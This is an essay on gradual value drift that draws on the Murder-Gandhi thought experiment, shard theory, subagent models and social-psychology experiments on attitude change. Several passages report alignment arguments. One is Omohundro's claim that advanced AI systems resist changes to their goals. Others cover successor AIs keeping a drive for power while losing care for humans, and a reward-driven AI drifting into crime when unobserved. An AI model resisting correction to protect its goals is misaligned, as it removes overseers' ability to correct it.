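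Each version of Gandhi can have consistent, non-circular preferences about pacifism and money. The original Gandhi would refuse the final outcome, but he decides only whether to take the first pill.

### How far ahead Gandhi looks

Gandhi takes every pill if he looks only one pill ahead. He also takes them all if he plans to stop after five but doesn't foresee that he will make a new plan once he has taken five.

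A Gandhi who foresees the whole sequence does better, but how much better depends on how far ahead he expects his later selves to look. If he expects them to look only one pill ahead, he should refuse the first pill, since taking it eventually leads to what happens in Delhi. Alexander finds this odd, because Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid becoming someone almost indistinguishable from himself.

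Now suppose his later selves have foresight too. There will be exactly 100 offers, and they end if he refuses one. Each Gandhi will take up to five more pills for the money, but would rather stop where he is than take six or more. Alexander doesn't work this case out, but it is easy to solve by working backward from the last offer. Any Gandhi with five offers or fewer left takes them all. The Gandhi with six left, who has taken 94 pills, knows that taking one more would lead to taking all six, so he refuses. Earlier Gandhis can count on him to stop there. Repeating the argument gives a stopping place at every sixth pill: 94, 88, 82 and so on down to 10 and 4. The original Gandhi takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops, because taking a fifth would lead to taking ten.

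That result is impressive for someone who has made no promises, but it depends on predicting exactly how many offers there will be. With 101 offers he takes five pills, and with 102 he takes none. Someone who announced one extra offer each time he was about to stop could get him to take as many pills as they liked. If the offers have no known end, he has no starting point for the calculation. Six different patterns of stopping places then fit the facts equally well, and he can't choose among them by foresight alone.

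Gandhi doesn't need such a forecast if he can bind himself. Alexander suggests that he swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He then earns $5 million no matter how many offers he gets. But after five pills, he will be eager to swear a new oath at 90% instead. The friend's threat will stop him only if he values the possessions more than the additional $5 million he could earn by taking five more pills.

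The oath works because the pills weaken Gandhi's reluctance to kill but not his respect for oaths. Influences in ordinary life may be less selective. A job that gradually makes someone care less about customers may also make them care less about promises, including promises to themselves.

### The fence and what it protects

A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people settle on without discussing it because it stands out. For example, two people who forgot to say where they would meet might both go to the clock at the railway station. Alexander's "Schelling fence" is a Schelling point on a slippery slope, one that someone credibly commits to defend. His example is a computer game that he wants to stop playing at midnight, but when midnight comes, ten more minutes always looks worth it. If he has settled on midnight beforehand, he can see the choice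 as between stopping now and probably playing all night, and that frightens him into switching off.

When the offers had no known end, foresight was not enough to single out one of the six patterns. Any of them would work if all the Gandhis expected the same one, and a fence at a number that stands out gives them one to expect. Some psychologists describe personal rules in general as bargains between a person's successive selves. The fence also fits Elson's picture of the self-torturer, in which many stopping points are equally good and the only mistake is to keep looking for the best one.

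But the fear of playing all night has the same weakness as Bratman's argument. Somebody who plays until ten past twelve may well stop at the end of the next turn, and Alexander concedes that the end of a turn can serve as a fallback. The more fallbacks a person can see, the less reason they have to stop at midnight. Tenenbaum and Raffman observe that people who take a break from an important memo to browse the web usually just stop in time, without any device for choosing when. Fences can also move and then hold. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and Alexander supposes that this exception to free speech has become a new dividing line through tradition.

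A more serious objection is that a fence protects a position but not the values behind it. In Gandhi's case it protects both, because only the pills are changing him, so limiting the pills limits the change in his values. But someone could pledge a tenth of their income to charity and keep the pledge for twenty years while caring a little less each year. The pledge would preserve the donations but not the concern that prompted it. If the person is ever released from the pledge, they may immediately start acting on the values they have by then.

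The reply is that keeping to a rule strengthens the value it expresses. Meissner's small yearly donations are meant to work this way, and perhaps they do. But a person can also keep a rule with growing resentment and blame the value for it. Which of these happens is a question about psychology, and we can't answer it from a story about pills in which an oath won't restore the 5% Gandhi has lost.

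### A case with both features

The self-torturer cannot feel the effect of a single turn of the dial, but his values don't change. At setting 1,000 he minds pain as much as he ever did and strongly objects to where he has ended up. Gandhi's values do change, but he knows about every step and could say at any time how many pills he has taken. Unnoticed value drift would require both changing values and imperceptible steps. Neither case combines them, so neither settles whether such drift can happen or what would prevent it.

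Suppose a loan officer's targets rise every week by too little for her to notice. To meet them, each week she must lend to people who are slightly less able to repay. The work also reduces her concern for borrowers by 1% a week, and she doesn't notice that either. Nobody has told her that the job changes people.

| | Self-torturer | Murder-Gandhi | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the values change? | No | Yes, by 1% a pill | Yes, by 1% a week |
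| Can the agent feel a single step? | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Does the agent know that a step has happened? | Yes, he turned the dial | Yes, he took the pill | No |
| Who minds the outcome most? | The man at 1,000 | The original Gandhi | The officer as she was at the start |

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a partly similar case, an "amnesiac self-torturer" who forgets his earlier turns, attributes his pain to an accidental injury and has no reason to expect further offers. He seems rational at every turn, even though he ends up wishing he could pay the money back. The loan officer knows as little as he does, but after 69 weeks, with half her concern gone, she may not even wish things had gone differently.

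How far she goes depends partly on how fast the harm grows and how fast her concern fades. Suppose we replace pain with harm to borrowers in Elson's example, so that the harm grows by about a third with every rise in the targets, and she weighs each rise accurately by her values at the time. If she loses 1% of her concern with each rise, she still stops at the tenth. If she loses 15%, she goes on to the 22nd, where the harm is about five times the benefit by her original values. If she loses 25%, she never stops. When harm grows this steeply, a slow loss of concern makes little difference. But if each rise does only as much harm as the one before, she never stops even with a 1% loss, because a rise that she accepted in the first week looks slightly more acceptable in every later week.

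Several of the remedies fail here. The officer doesn't know she is taking steps, so she can't plan to stop after a certain number of them or do the calculation that saved the foresighted Gandhi. Tenenbaum and Raffman permit an agent to refuse only if she knows that the choice will recur and that always choosing the same way would defeat the project. The officer doesn't know this, so by their standard she may be making no mistake, and better reasoning about each loan would not help her.

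She could still suspect that jobs like hers change people, and decide at the start to leave on a fixed date. She wouldn't need to notice any change in herself, but to choose the date she would need some idea of how fast the change happens. If she allows herself two years, she leaves with about 35% of her original concern, assuming she still wants to leave.

White's question is more robust because it is about what it would have been reasonable to plan before any of this started. The officer can ask it even if she made no plan. But she has to answer it with the concern she has in week 69, and she may find that a reasonable plan would have allowed roughly what she has done. Andreou's categories have the same problem, since the officer may by now call lending normal that she once called shabby.

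A fixed rule about conduct survives best. Suppose that in her first week she resolves never to approve a loan whose repayments would take more than a third of the borrower's income. To keep that rule, she only has to notice when an application exceeds the limit, even if she doesn't notice that the targets are creeping up or that her concern is fading. The rule has to be precise, because a resolution to "lend responsibly" would change with her sense of what is responsible. It will last longer if someone else can enforce it and has their own reasons to do so. However, her concern can keep falling by 1% a week while she follows the rule, and the rule guards only against the problems she thought of at the start. It will also get in her way if she learns something that gives her a good reason to change her mind.

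A written record from her first week would reveal the change, like the diary in the toy model, but it helps most if she reads it early. By week 69, she cares half as much as she did when she wrote it, so instead of being alarmed she may just think she used to be naive.

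## Whether a unified agent is safer than a fragmented one

By week 69, the loan officer had lost half her concern for borrowers, and she could judge herself only by the concern she had left. People are rarely that uniform. She might have stopped worrying about borrowers at work but still worry at home about a neighbour who is behind on the rent. Part of her could then object to what she does at work, if the subject ever came up.

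An agent is *unified* if all its choices come from one consistent set of values. It is *fragmented* if they come from several partly independent sets of values or beliefs that are active in different situations. Either kind might seem safer. Most of the support for each view is argument, and the empirical evidence comes mainly from experiments on belief and learning and from studies of twins.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

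The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the best-known argument for unity in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he predicts that a robot that cares only about playing chess would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Its preference for futures with more chess is enough to make it resist, even if it has no attachment to its own character. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later refined the argument and called the tendency "goal-content integrity".

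Omohundro also thinks that agents have reason to become unified. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person can spend all their money on travel and end up where they started. Competitors and natural selection create pressure to remove only the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting, but an agent that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove the others too.

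A unified agent may sometimes choose to change its own goals. It might add a taste for revenge and let its enemies know, to make its threats believable. A very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer altered goals to destruction. Omohundro considers such cases rare, but a single standard doesn't protect the agent in any of them, because it accepts the change to serve its present goals. The marketer could also return next month, when the agent's original goals are weaker, which puts the agent in much the same position as Gandhi with his pills.

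A more serious limitation is that the argument gives an agent a reason to guard its goals but no way to tell when they are changing. Omohundro warns that a self-modification that subtly altered a system's goals could make it behave badly, judged by its current goals, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. That precaution works for an agent that modifies itself on purpose, but the loan officer never had a proposed change to examine.

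Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, gives human examples. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them. A man leading a long disarmament project would turn down a meditation workshop that promised to leave him at peace with the world exactly as it is. Both of them can see the change coming. Byrnes regards goal protection as a strong default that is not inevitable, since people are often happy to see their desires change over the decades and call it getting wiser. (He allows that cynics may call this rationalising what nobody can prevent.)

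In an earlier post, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes argues that an agent uses its current values to judge whether to change itself. In his example, if a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon would not respond by convincing himself that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. A commenter replied that humans fail at this all the time.

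### How consistency can spread a change

Suppose the loan officer comes to think that borrowers who can't repay knew the risk and have only themselves to blame. If she is fragmented, she may think this way only at work, but if she is unified, she will sooner or later apply the same view to her neighbour, her brother's debts and how she votes on unemployment benefits, without any further influence. This would feel to her like thinking the matter through, and she would probably be proud of it.

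Consistency can also reverse the change. She might find it so plainly unfair to think of her brother this way that she gives up her view about borrowers. Whether unity spreads the change or reverses it depends on which of the two judgements she gives up, and the demand for consistency doesn't determine which. Experiments can at least test whether people who prize consistency change more after a small act.

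It is also doubtful that people are unified enough for any of this to apply. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the forum writer DragonGod argues that neither humans nor other animals behave as if they were maximising one fixed measure of value. Friendship and play helped mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as evidence that intelligent creatures normally end up with changeable values tied to situations, but describes the post as low-confidence speculation. One commenter replies that agents will tend to resolve conflicts among the things they care about most, but won't adopt a single measure for everything, because that would go against the preferences they already have.

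DragonGod asked another critic whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple goal. Most people would presumably refuse for Omohundro's reason, because after taking the pill they would stop pursuing much of what they now care about. If so, a fragmented agent that protects its goals has a reason to stay fragmented.

### Shard theory and the atheist at church

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed to explain how human values form, describes a fragmented agent. When something is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. A child who sees a lollipop, picks it up and enjoys it becomes more likely to do the same next time, and to go where the lollipops are. Over the years, this learning produces many "shards", each of which influences decisions in certain situations. In this theory, value drift is a substantial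 change in the relative influence of the shards that are active in everyday situations. A shard can lose relative influence without getting weaker if others grow stronger.

Turner's main example is Alice, an atheist who starts dating a religious man called Rick. Time with Rick is rewarding, so she comes to value making him happy and having him like her. Converting would serve both values very well. But she also has values that oppose changing her religion to please a boyfriend, and some part of her predicts that opposition, so she never thinks of the plan in those terms. Instead, she thinks that going to church with him would be respectful, that it might be interesting, that they would spend more time together, and that she can always leave if she notices herself being persuaded.

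So she goes to church and enjoys it. The reward strengthens what she was thinking and doing at the time, including going to church, and she begins to value religious life. Turner says the drift happens at this point, before she has changed her mind about God. Eventually she converts, and Rick is happier and likes her more.

Her last reason for going is that she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. This protects her only if the persuasion comes in steps large enough for her to notice, and if she still wants to leave when she does.

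One commenter objected to the hidden plan because, according to shard theory, all shards share one model of the world. If the values attached to Rick can favour church because it leads to conversion, the values attached to atheism can use the same prediction and should oppose church as strongly as they would oppose conversion. Turner replied that some planning probably happens below awareness, and that a prediction made there may not be available to every shard, even if they all use the same model at other times. He called this his best guess and had already said he was unsure how the mechanism would work. He also suspects that the other shards partly detect what is going on, which would explain how people can learn to rationalise less.

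Another commenter explained the story without a hidden plan. As Alice thinks about church, the idea of converting feels bad to her, but the idea of sitting close to Rick feels good, even in church. Being there while privately thinking that it's all wrong is consistent with her beliefs. The thoughts that fit well enough with all her values persist and get more detailed, until they amount to a decision to go. Enjoying the morning then reinforces everything about it, and more thoughts of the same kind follow. Rick ends up happy, though no part of her was aiming for that. Turner said this didn't sound quite right to him, but he couldn't yet say why.

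The second version seems more plausible for slow drift because it requires only ordinary learning. It is also more worrying for anyone who hopes to catch drift by examining their motives. An honest friend might uncover a concealed plan by asking Alice whether she would still go if Rick moved away, but if she had no plan, she could answer every such question truthfully in the first month and still convert. Both versions are speculation about how a mind might work, and nobody has observed either process in a real person like Alice.

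### When an existing value blocks a new habit

A second case from the shard-theory discussions suggests that fragmented agents are less vulnerable than Alice's case implies. A man who loves mathematics studies it every evening. One evening he takes ketamine first, and he enjoys himself but studies terribly. This single reward only slightly strengthens the habit of taking ketamine before studying, but he also learns that same evening that ketamine ruins his mathematics. Because he already loves the subject, knowing this is enough to stop him from doing it again.

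The person who proposed this also suggested an experiment that would train an artificial agent in a game that rewards it for jumping high, then add green potions that make it jump less well but multiply its reward so much that it gains overall. They predicted that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them, because it would already tend to avoid whatever hurts its jumping. The experiment had not been run when someone later asked about the results.

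Even if the prediction is right, the protection depends on the damage being obvious. Suppose the ketamine made each evening's work 0.1% worse. The man would have no terrible evening to learn from, and the habit would keep getting stronger. Similarly, nothing about any particular Sunday conflicted with Alice's other values. A mechanism like this would stop most large, abrupt changes but let gradual ones through, so people's values could end up changing mainly by gradual steps.

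*The heritability of human values*, an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, objects that shard theory leaves too much to learning. Twin and adoption studies have found that genetic differences account for a good part of the differences between people in many values, including about 40% for political values. These findings describe variation across a population, so they don't imply that 40% of anyone's politics is fixed or show how far one person can move. A commenter replied that people can still learn their values from inborn rewards even if those rewards change as the body develops, as sex drive does at puberty. That seems right, but genes could still pull a person's values back when they drift. If Alice has always found ceremonies tedious, church will reward her less each week than it would reward someone who loves them.

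Miller adds that for many values, growing up in the same household has surprisingly little effect on how alike people are as adults. This counts against the view that years of small shared influences must add up. The influences could still affect each person, though, because two siblings may react in opposite ways to the same political talk at dinner.

### Parts that can refuse

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* gives the fragments a more formal power, the veto. He imagines someone who prefers pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms to pizza with only one of them, and prefers either one to plain cheese. This person won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni, yet isn't indifferent between the two, so no single utility function (a numerical score for every option) describes them. A committee of two describes them exactly, if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms,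 and each vetoes any change that leaves them with less.

Wentworth argues that as long as preferences don't run in a circle and the options are finite, some committee whose members each have an ordinary utility function and a veto will reproduce those preferences. For the pizza, two members are enough. He suggests that such a committee may describe people better than one set of goals does.

If the members' values stay fixed, vetoes are a strong defence. The committee can move only in directions that no member minds, so a long series of small steps can't sacrifice one member to the others. A member who cared only about pain and could tell any two settings apart would have vetoed the self-torturer's first turn, but one who objected only when it could feel a difference between neighbouring settings would have allowed every turn.

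But the members can veto only the changes put to them, and their own influence can shift without anyone proposing it. In Wentworth's example, a financial market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders. That distribution depends on their earlier trades, though no trader ever voted on it. Two markets with the same prices can therefore make different choices later. Turner's balance of power among shards could shift in the same way, through a series of decisions that every shard accepted.

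One commenter on the post suggested that real minds don't need unanimity, because usually only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision matter. If so, gradual weakening could have sudden effects. The officer's concern for borrowers might decline for a year while staying strong enough to stop a really bad loan. Once it fell just below that level, she would seem from the outside to have changed in a week.

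The psychologist George Ainslie instead divides a person over time. He starts from the observation that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far away, then switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close. Dividing a reward's size by one plus its delay, here measured in days, produces this pattern. Suppose a drink tonight is worth 6 and a clear head tomorrow is worth 10. The night before, the drink scores 6/2 = 3 and the clear head 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the person plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drink scores 6 and the clear head 10/2 = 5, so they drink.

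Now suppose they believe that tonight's choice will decide the next three evenings as well. The same formula gives the four drinks a total of 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5, and the four clear heads 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2, or about 12.8. The person stays sober, even though neither their tastes nor the rewards have changed. Ainslie therefore treats a personal rule as a bargain between successive selves, in which each resists temptation as long as it expects the later ones to do the same. A Schelling fence gives the selves an obvious line to agree on.

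The bargain also gives each self a reason to look for exceptions. If tonight is a birthday, a drink may not count as breaking the rule, and the person can have it without losing confidence that they will keep the rule tomorrow. Ainslie points out that people with a rule to protect have a motive not to recognise their lapses. This makes the lapses harder to detect. Someone with no rule about drinking has less reason to lose track of how much they drink.

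### Information that another part never consults

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's *The Fragmentation of Belief* uses experimental evidence to argue against the common picture of a person's beliefs as one connected web, in which a change anywhere leads to adjustments wherever consistency requires them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think people keep beliefs in separate stores, which different situations open. A contradiction within one store sets off a process to remove it, but a contradiction between two stores may last indefinitely because the person usually consults only one of them at a time.

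Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe an experiment in which participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the sixth said that there weren't. Ten minutes later, 90% of the people who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas in their answers. One person, asked why the fire was so intense, blamed the pressurised cylinders. Yet more than 90% could recall the correction when asked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's explanation is that people drew on one store of information to answer questions about the cause and a separate one to answer questions about corrections.

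Learned associations can also return after they seem to have been unlearned. If an animal learns in one room that a bell means food, then hears the bell without food in a second room until it stops responding, it will usually respond again in the first room without any new training. This happens in people too, and one study found it even after 160 trials of unlearning. If values behave similarly, someone who stopped feeling frustrated about inequality after moving to the Bay Area might feel that way again after moving home. A drinker who quit at a clinic might also crave alcohol again at home.

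A third experiment suggests that fragmentation may be useful. Participants guessed quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then guessed again either immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were worse on average, but the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially when they were three weeks apart, as if people had drawn on different information each time. It might therefore help to answer the same question about one's values in different places and moods.

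None of these experiments measured values. Bendaña and Mandelbaum concede that they don't know how to tell separate stores from one store that people search badly. The participants in the fire study may have named the paint and gas because nobody had given them another explanation. Still, the results show that people can possess a correction and fail to apply it where it matters. The loan officer may know at home what a missed payment does to a family, yet fail to consider it at work.

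If she ever noticed the conflict between her two attitudes, she might not resolve it in favour of the better one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the beliefs people most resist giving up are flattering ones about themselves, such as that they are good and smart, and suggest that this is because people keep copies of these beliefs in nearly every store. She would then have the belief that she is a good person available at the desk as well as at home. Faced with evidence that she treats borrowers badly, she could change how she treats them, decide that her treatment isn't bad, or put the evidence back in a store that she seldom opens at work.

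### Which values survive reflection

*Value drift threat models* gives a reason to be careful about unifying an agent by having it sit down and reconcile all of its values. People care about many things, including fun, but when they write moral philosophy and have to justify every thought to others, they tend to end up in what the post calls a "bland no-fun-land". Only some of the values that guide daily life are active during reflection. Someone who rebuilt their life around what they wrote would become more consistent, but might lose whatever they cared about that was hard to put into words.

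The post is mainly about AI systems that design their own successors. Suppose the first system cares about a thousand things, including humans. Power and better tools are useful in almost any environment, so each successor is likely to want them. But each may have a slightly different idea of what caring about humans means, and once the systems are powerful enough, nothing outside them corrects that idea. After many generations, the desire for power and better tools would survive, but care for humans probably wouldn't. A system that noticed this drift might stop it, but it might also see the change as moral progress, or be unable to stop, like an addict. This argument is an extrapolation, and a system could prevent the drift by checking each successor against the original.

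*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises a related possibility. When an agent has both desires about outcomes and desires to act well, for instance by being honest, its desires about outcomes may suppress the others in the long run. For example, a person who badly wants a project to succeed in ten years has a reason to get rid of any scruple that might slow it down. Wanting to be honest today gives them much less reason to plan for being honest in ten years. The parts of a fragmented agent are then unevenly matched, because only some of them plan ahead.

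If reflection can distort values, fixing them early is one possible safeguard, but it has its own problems. Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI system with two kinds of learning: one updates its picture of the world, and the other updates its desires in response to reward. If its desires keep updating, they will fit the reward more and more closely, including any mistakes in the reward. A system rewarded for approval may learn to get approval by force. If its desires stop updating early, it keeps whatever it happened to want at that point. Those desires may still change in effect, because a desire for "human flourishing" depends on what the system takes flourishing to be, and that shifts as it learns. The loan officer's commitment to "responsible lending" could change in the same way.

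Byrnes thinks people avoid some of the first problem by updating selectively. He imagines an all-powerful being who secretly offers him a series of increasingly bad deals at the expense of distant aliens. On the first day, a speck of dust in one alien's eye would save 100,000 people from HIV, and he accepts. By the tenth day, he could have billions of aliens vaporised in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and he is appalled. He thinks the early deals don't teach him to accept the later ones, even though nobody would ever find out, because people learn compassion in the presence of others and mostly don't unlearn it in their absence. Thinking about the victims also hurts, which counts against each deal. An AI system whose reward depended only on whether it was caught would have no such check, and could progress from minor rule-breaking to serious crimes.

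A commenter answered that people lived alongside slaves for most of history without objecting, so compassion must owe a lot to culture and reasoning. This reply is fair and weakens the comparison. If people can learn whose suffering counts, they can presumably also unlearn it even while they can see the victims, as the loan officer does.

### Entry, spread, detection and repair

| | Unified agent | Fragmented agent | Basis |
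|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | One standard screens every change that the agent foresees | A change has to suit only the values active at the time, unless another part can veto it | Argument |
| Spread | A change may reach every situation, or the agent's other judgements may reverse it | A change tends to stay where it began | Argument; experiments have found such limits for beliefs and learned associations |
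| Detection | The agent has to rely on memory, records or other people | The agent can also compare its parts with each other | Argument; the fire study shows that people may fail to make such comparisons |
| Repair | One correction reaches everything, but the changed values choose it | Older values may survive elsewhere, but a correction made in one situation may fail in another | Argument; experiments have found learned associations returning |

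Suppose, in the toy model, that concern for other people matters in ten kinds of situation, and that the officer's job lowers it by 0.01 a day in one of them. If she is fragmented, her concern at work falls by 3.65 in a year and her concern in the other nine situations doesn't change. If she is unified and her concern elsewhere changes to match her concern at work, it falls by 3.65 in all ten. If she is unified and her concern in every situation moves to the average of the ten each day, it falls by 0.001 a day in all of them, or 0.365 in a year.

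The average is the hardest of the three to notice, although it looks like the best because no situation changes very much. With a threshold of 0.1 and a memory that moves 5% of the way towards the present each day, the gap she feels between her memory and her present concern levels off at 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. She never notices, although her concern has fallen everywhere by more than three times the threshold. At 0.01 a day, in one situation or in all ten, she would notice after about two weeks with the same memory. The fragmented officer doesn't need a memory to notice, because after ten days her concern is already 0.1 lower at work than at home, and the difference keeps growing.

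A unified agent is probably safer from influences it can anticipate, such as cigarettes or a pill. A fragmented agent seems safer from small, unannounced ones as long as it compares its parts, but few people do that without a prompt. The loan officer could ask herself at home what she would think of a lender who treated her neighbour the way she treated that day's applicants, without having to remember how she felt in her first week. The question works only while the concern she feels at home is intact, and that concern may soon weaken if her attitudes at work carry over to her home life.

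## Experiments on small acts, changed attitudes and what people notice

Suppose the loan officer approves a loan that she would have refused a month ago. Nobody has argued with her about borrowers, and she has learned nothing new about them. Even so, two theories in social psychology predict that approving the loan will change how she feels about such loans.

According to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts clash. For the loan officer, "This family can't repay" clashes with "I lent them the money". She can't take the loan back, so the easiest way to feel better is to decide that the family will probably manage. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, explains such changes without discomfort. People are often unsure what they think, according to this theory, and work it out from what they do,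 as an onlooker would. The officer remembers approving several loans like this one and concludes that she can't mind them very much.

Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, treat discomfort as the critical difference between dissonance theory and self-perception theory. This difference also matters to someone who hopes to notice their own values changing, because dissonance involves a moment of unease that an alert person might question, while self-perception may involve no feeling at all.

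Most experiments in this area measure either an *attitude*, which is how favourably someone regards a particular thing (such as a rise in tuition fees), or a preference between two items. Values are broader and probably harder to change, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

### Agreeing to something small

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the best-known experiments on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique. In one, a researcher went door to door in California with a trivial request, such as displaying a tiny sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, someone else asked the same people to put up a large, ugly sign in their front garden. Those who had agreed to the small request were much more likely to accept the large sign than people who had received no earlier request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing had changed how people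 saw themselves. Later meta-analyses also found an effect, but a much smaller one on average, and many individual studies found none.

Even a large effect would not show that anyone had come to care more about road safety. Someone who has put up one sign may accept the next because refusing would look odd. *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) models this kind of motive. In the model, people choose between red and blue in public, twice. Some know exactly which colour they prefer, while the others have only hints, which can be wrong. People who know their preference never switch, so switching reveals that someone didn't know. Everyone likes to look as if they know what they prefer, which gives those who don't know a reason to stick with their first choice.

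Suppose a woman who is unsure gets a hint for red that is right 60% of the time, and chooses red. She then gets a hint for blue that is right 70% of the time. The probability that she really prefers red is now

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39

Going by the hints alone, she should switch to blue, which would raise her chance of getting the colour she prefers from 0.39 to 0.61. But switching would show onlookers that she doesn't know her own preferences. If half of all people know theirs, onlookers who see her stay with red will still think there is an even chance that she knows hers. In the model, she stays with red if a reputation for knowing her own mind is worth at least 0.43 times as much to her as getting the right colour.

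So she sticks with red although she now thinks blue would probably suit her better. Her early act keeps her later acts consistent with it without making her like red more. Falk and Zimmermann add that she can be her own audience, if she remembers what she did more easily than why she did it. That version is closer to Bem's theory, and in it an early act would have some influence on what she believes about herself.

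Their experiments also measured behaviour. In one, people who had committed to an estimate gave too little weight to useful information that arrived afterwards, and earned less money as a result. In another, the researchers tempted people into making a biased statement that cost them little or nothing, then made a related request. Making the statement changed how people then behaved towards others. This result is close to that of the foot-in-the-door experiment, and it leaves the same doubt about whether anybody's concern for others had changed.

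### Writing what one does not believe

Dissonance researchers have mostly used a design called induced compliance, in which people argue for something they oppose. A student who is against higher fees writes a short essay in favour of them, then reports what she thinks. The researcher reminds some students that they may refuse and simply instructs the others to write. The theory predicts that the students who felt free will change their minds more, because the others can tell themselves that they had no choice. In an experiment by Croyle and Cooper from 1983, with ten students in each group, the difference was 2.4 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally vary, and in social psychology even half of one is a fairly large effect.)

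*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 participants. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic. Two groups of students had up to five minutes to list arguments for the rise, supposedly for a university committee. A third group suggested other policies for future committees to look into. Most students had given their opinion in a survey about two weeks earlier.

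| What students wrote | Support for the policy afterwards, from 1 to 9 | Average change since the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions about other policies, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who were free to refuse felt freer, but having the choice made no difference to their attitudes. Writing the arguments shifted attitudes by about half a point on the nine-point scale, or 0.26 standard deviations. Students who wrote about something else also moved by half a point, so the total change since the survey among those who wrote the arguments was about twice the effect of writing them. None of the groups came close to supporting the policy.

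It isn't clear why writing the essay changed students' attitudes. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who didn't, which self-perception theory does not predict. But among the students who wrote against their own view and were free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what one would expect if they had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. (Perhaps the most opposed students found the task most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade.) A simpler explanation is that the students persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, some of which seemed decent. Vaidis and colleagues say they can't rule this out. In *When replication fails*, a reply to commentaries on the replication, Sleegers et al. (2024) conclude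 that there are substantial concerns about the reliability of the whole design.

If the result carries over to work, the loan officer can't protect her attitudes by telling herself that she only does what her targets require. If self-persuasion is the right explanation, the paperwork may affect her attitudes more than the lending does. A bank that requires a paragraph on why each borrower will manage has her writing a short essay several times a day.

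### Liking what one has chosen

The loan officer also chooses between applicants, and choosing may change how she sees them afterwards. In the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. Studies kept finding that people rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the ratings can move apart even if nobody's preferences change, a problem that applies to half a century of these studies. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains their objection.

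Suppose a person's real liking for any record is either 6 or 8, with equal probability, and never changes. Each rating they give is one point too high or one point too low, again with equal probability. They rate two records, A and B, and give both a 7. Each record may be a 6 that they overrated or an 8 that they underrated, so there are four equally likely cases. They then choose the record they really like more, or either one if they like both equally.

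| Real liking for A and B | Real liking for the chosen record | Real liking for the rejected record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.5 |

When the person rates the records again, the errors cancel out on average, so the chosen record goes from 7 to 7.5 and the rejected one from 7 to 6.5. The choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings were too crude to show, though it can look as if it pushed the records a full point apart.

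Izuma and Murayama simulated this with more realistic numbers and got the same result. The false effect almost disappeared when one record was clearly better than the other. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because an easy choice should cause little discomfort, so the error had looked like confirmation of the theory. People can make the same mistake about their own lives. Someone who took one of two equally attractive jobs, and a year later cares much more about that employer's cause than the other's, may have cared slightly more about it from the start.

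One way to deal with the problem is to have a comparison group rate the items twice before choosing. In the example, the two records still come out a point apart, although the choice came too late to affect either rating. If the gap is larger among people who choose between the two ratings, as is usual, the extra must come from choosing. Chen and Risen found no extra gap in their first study. In their second, where they made the choice matter more to participants, the extra gap just missed statistical significance.

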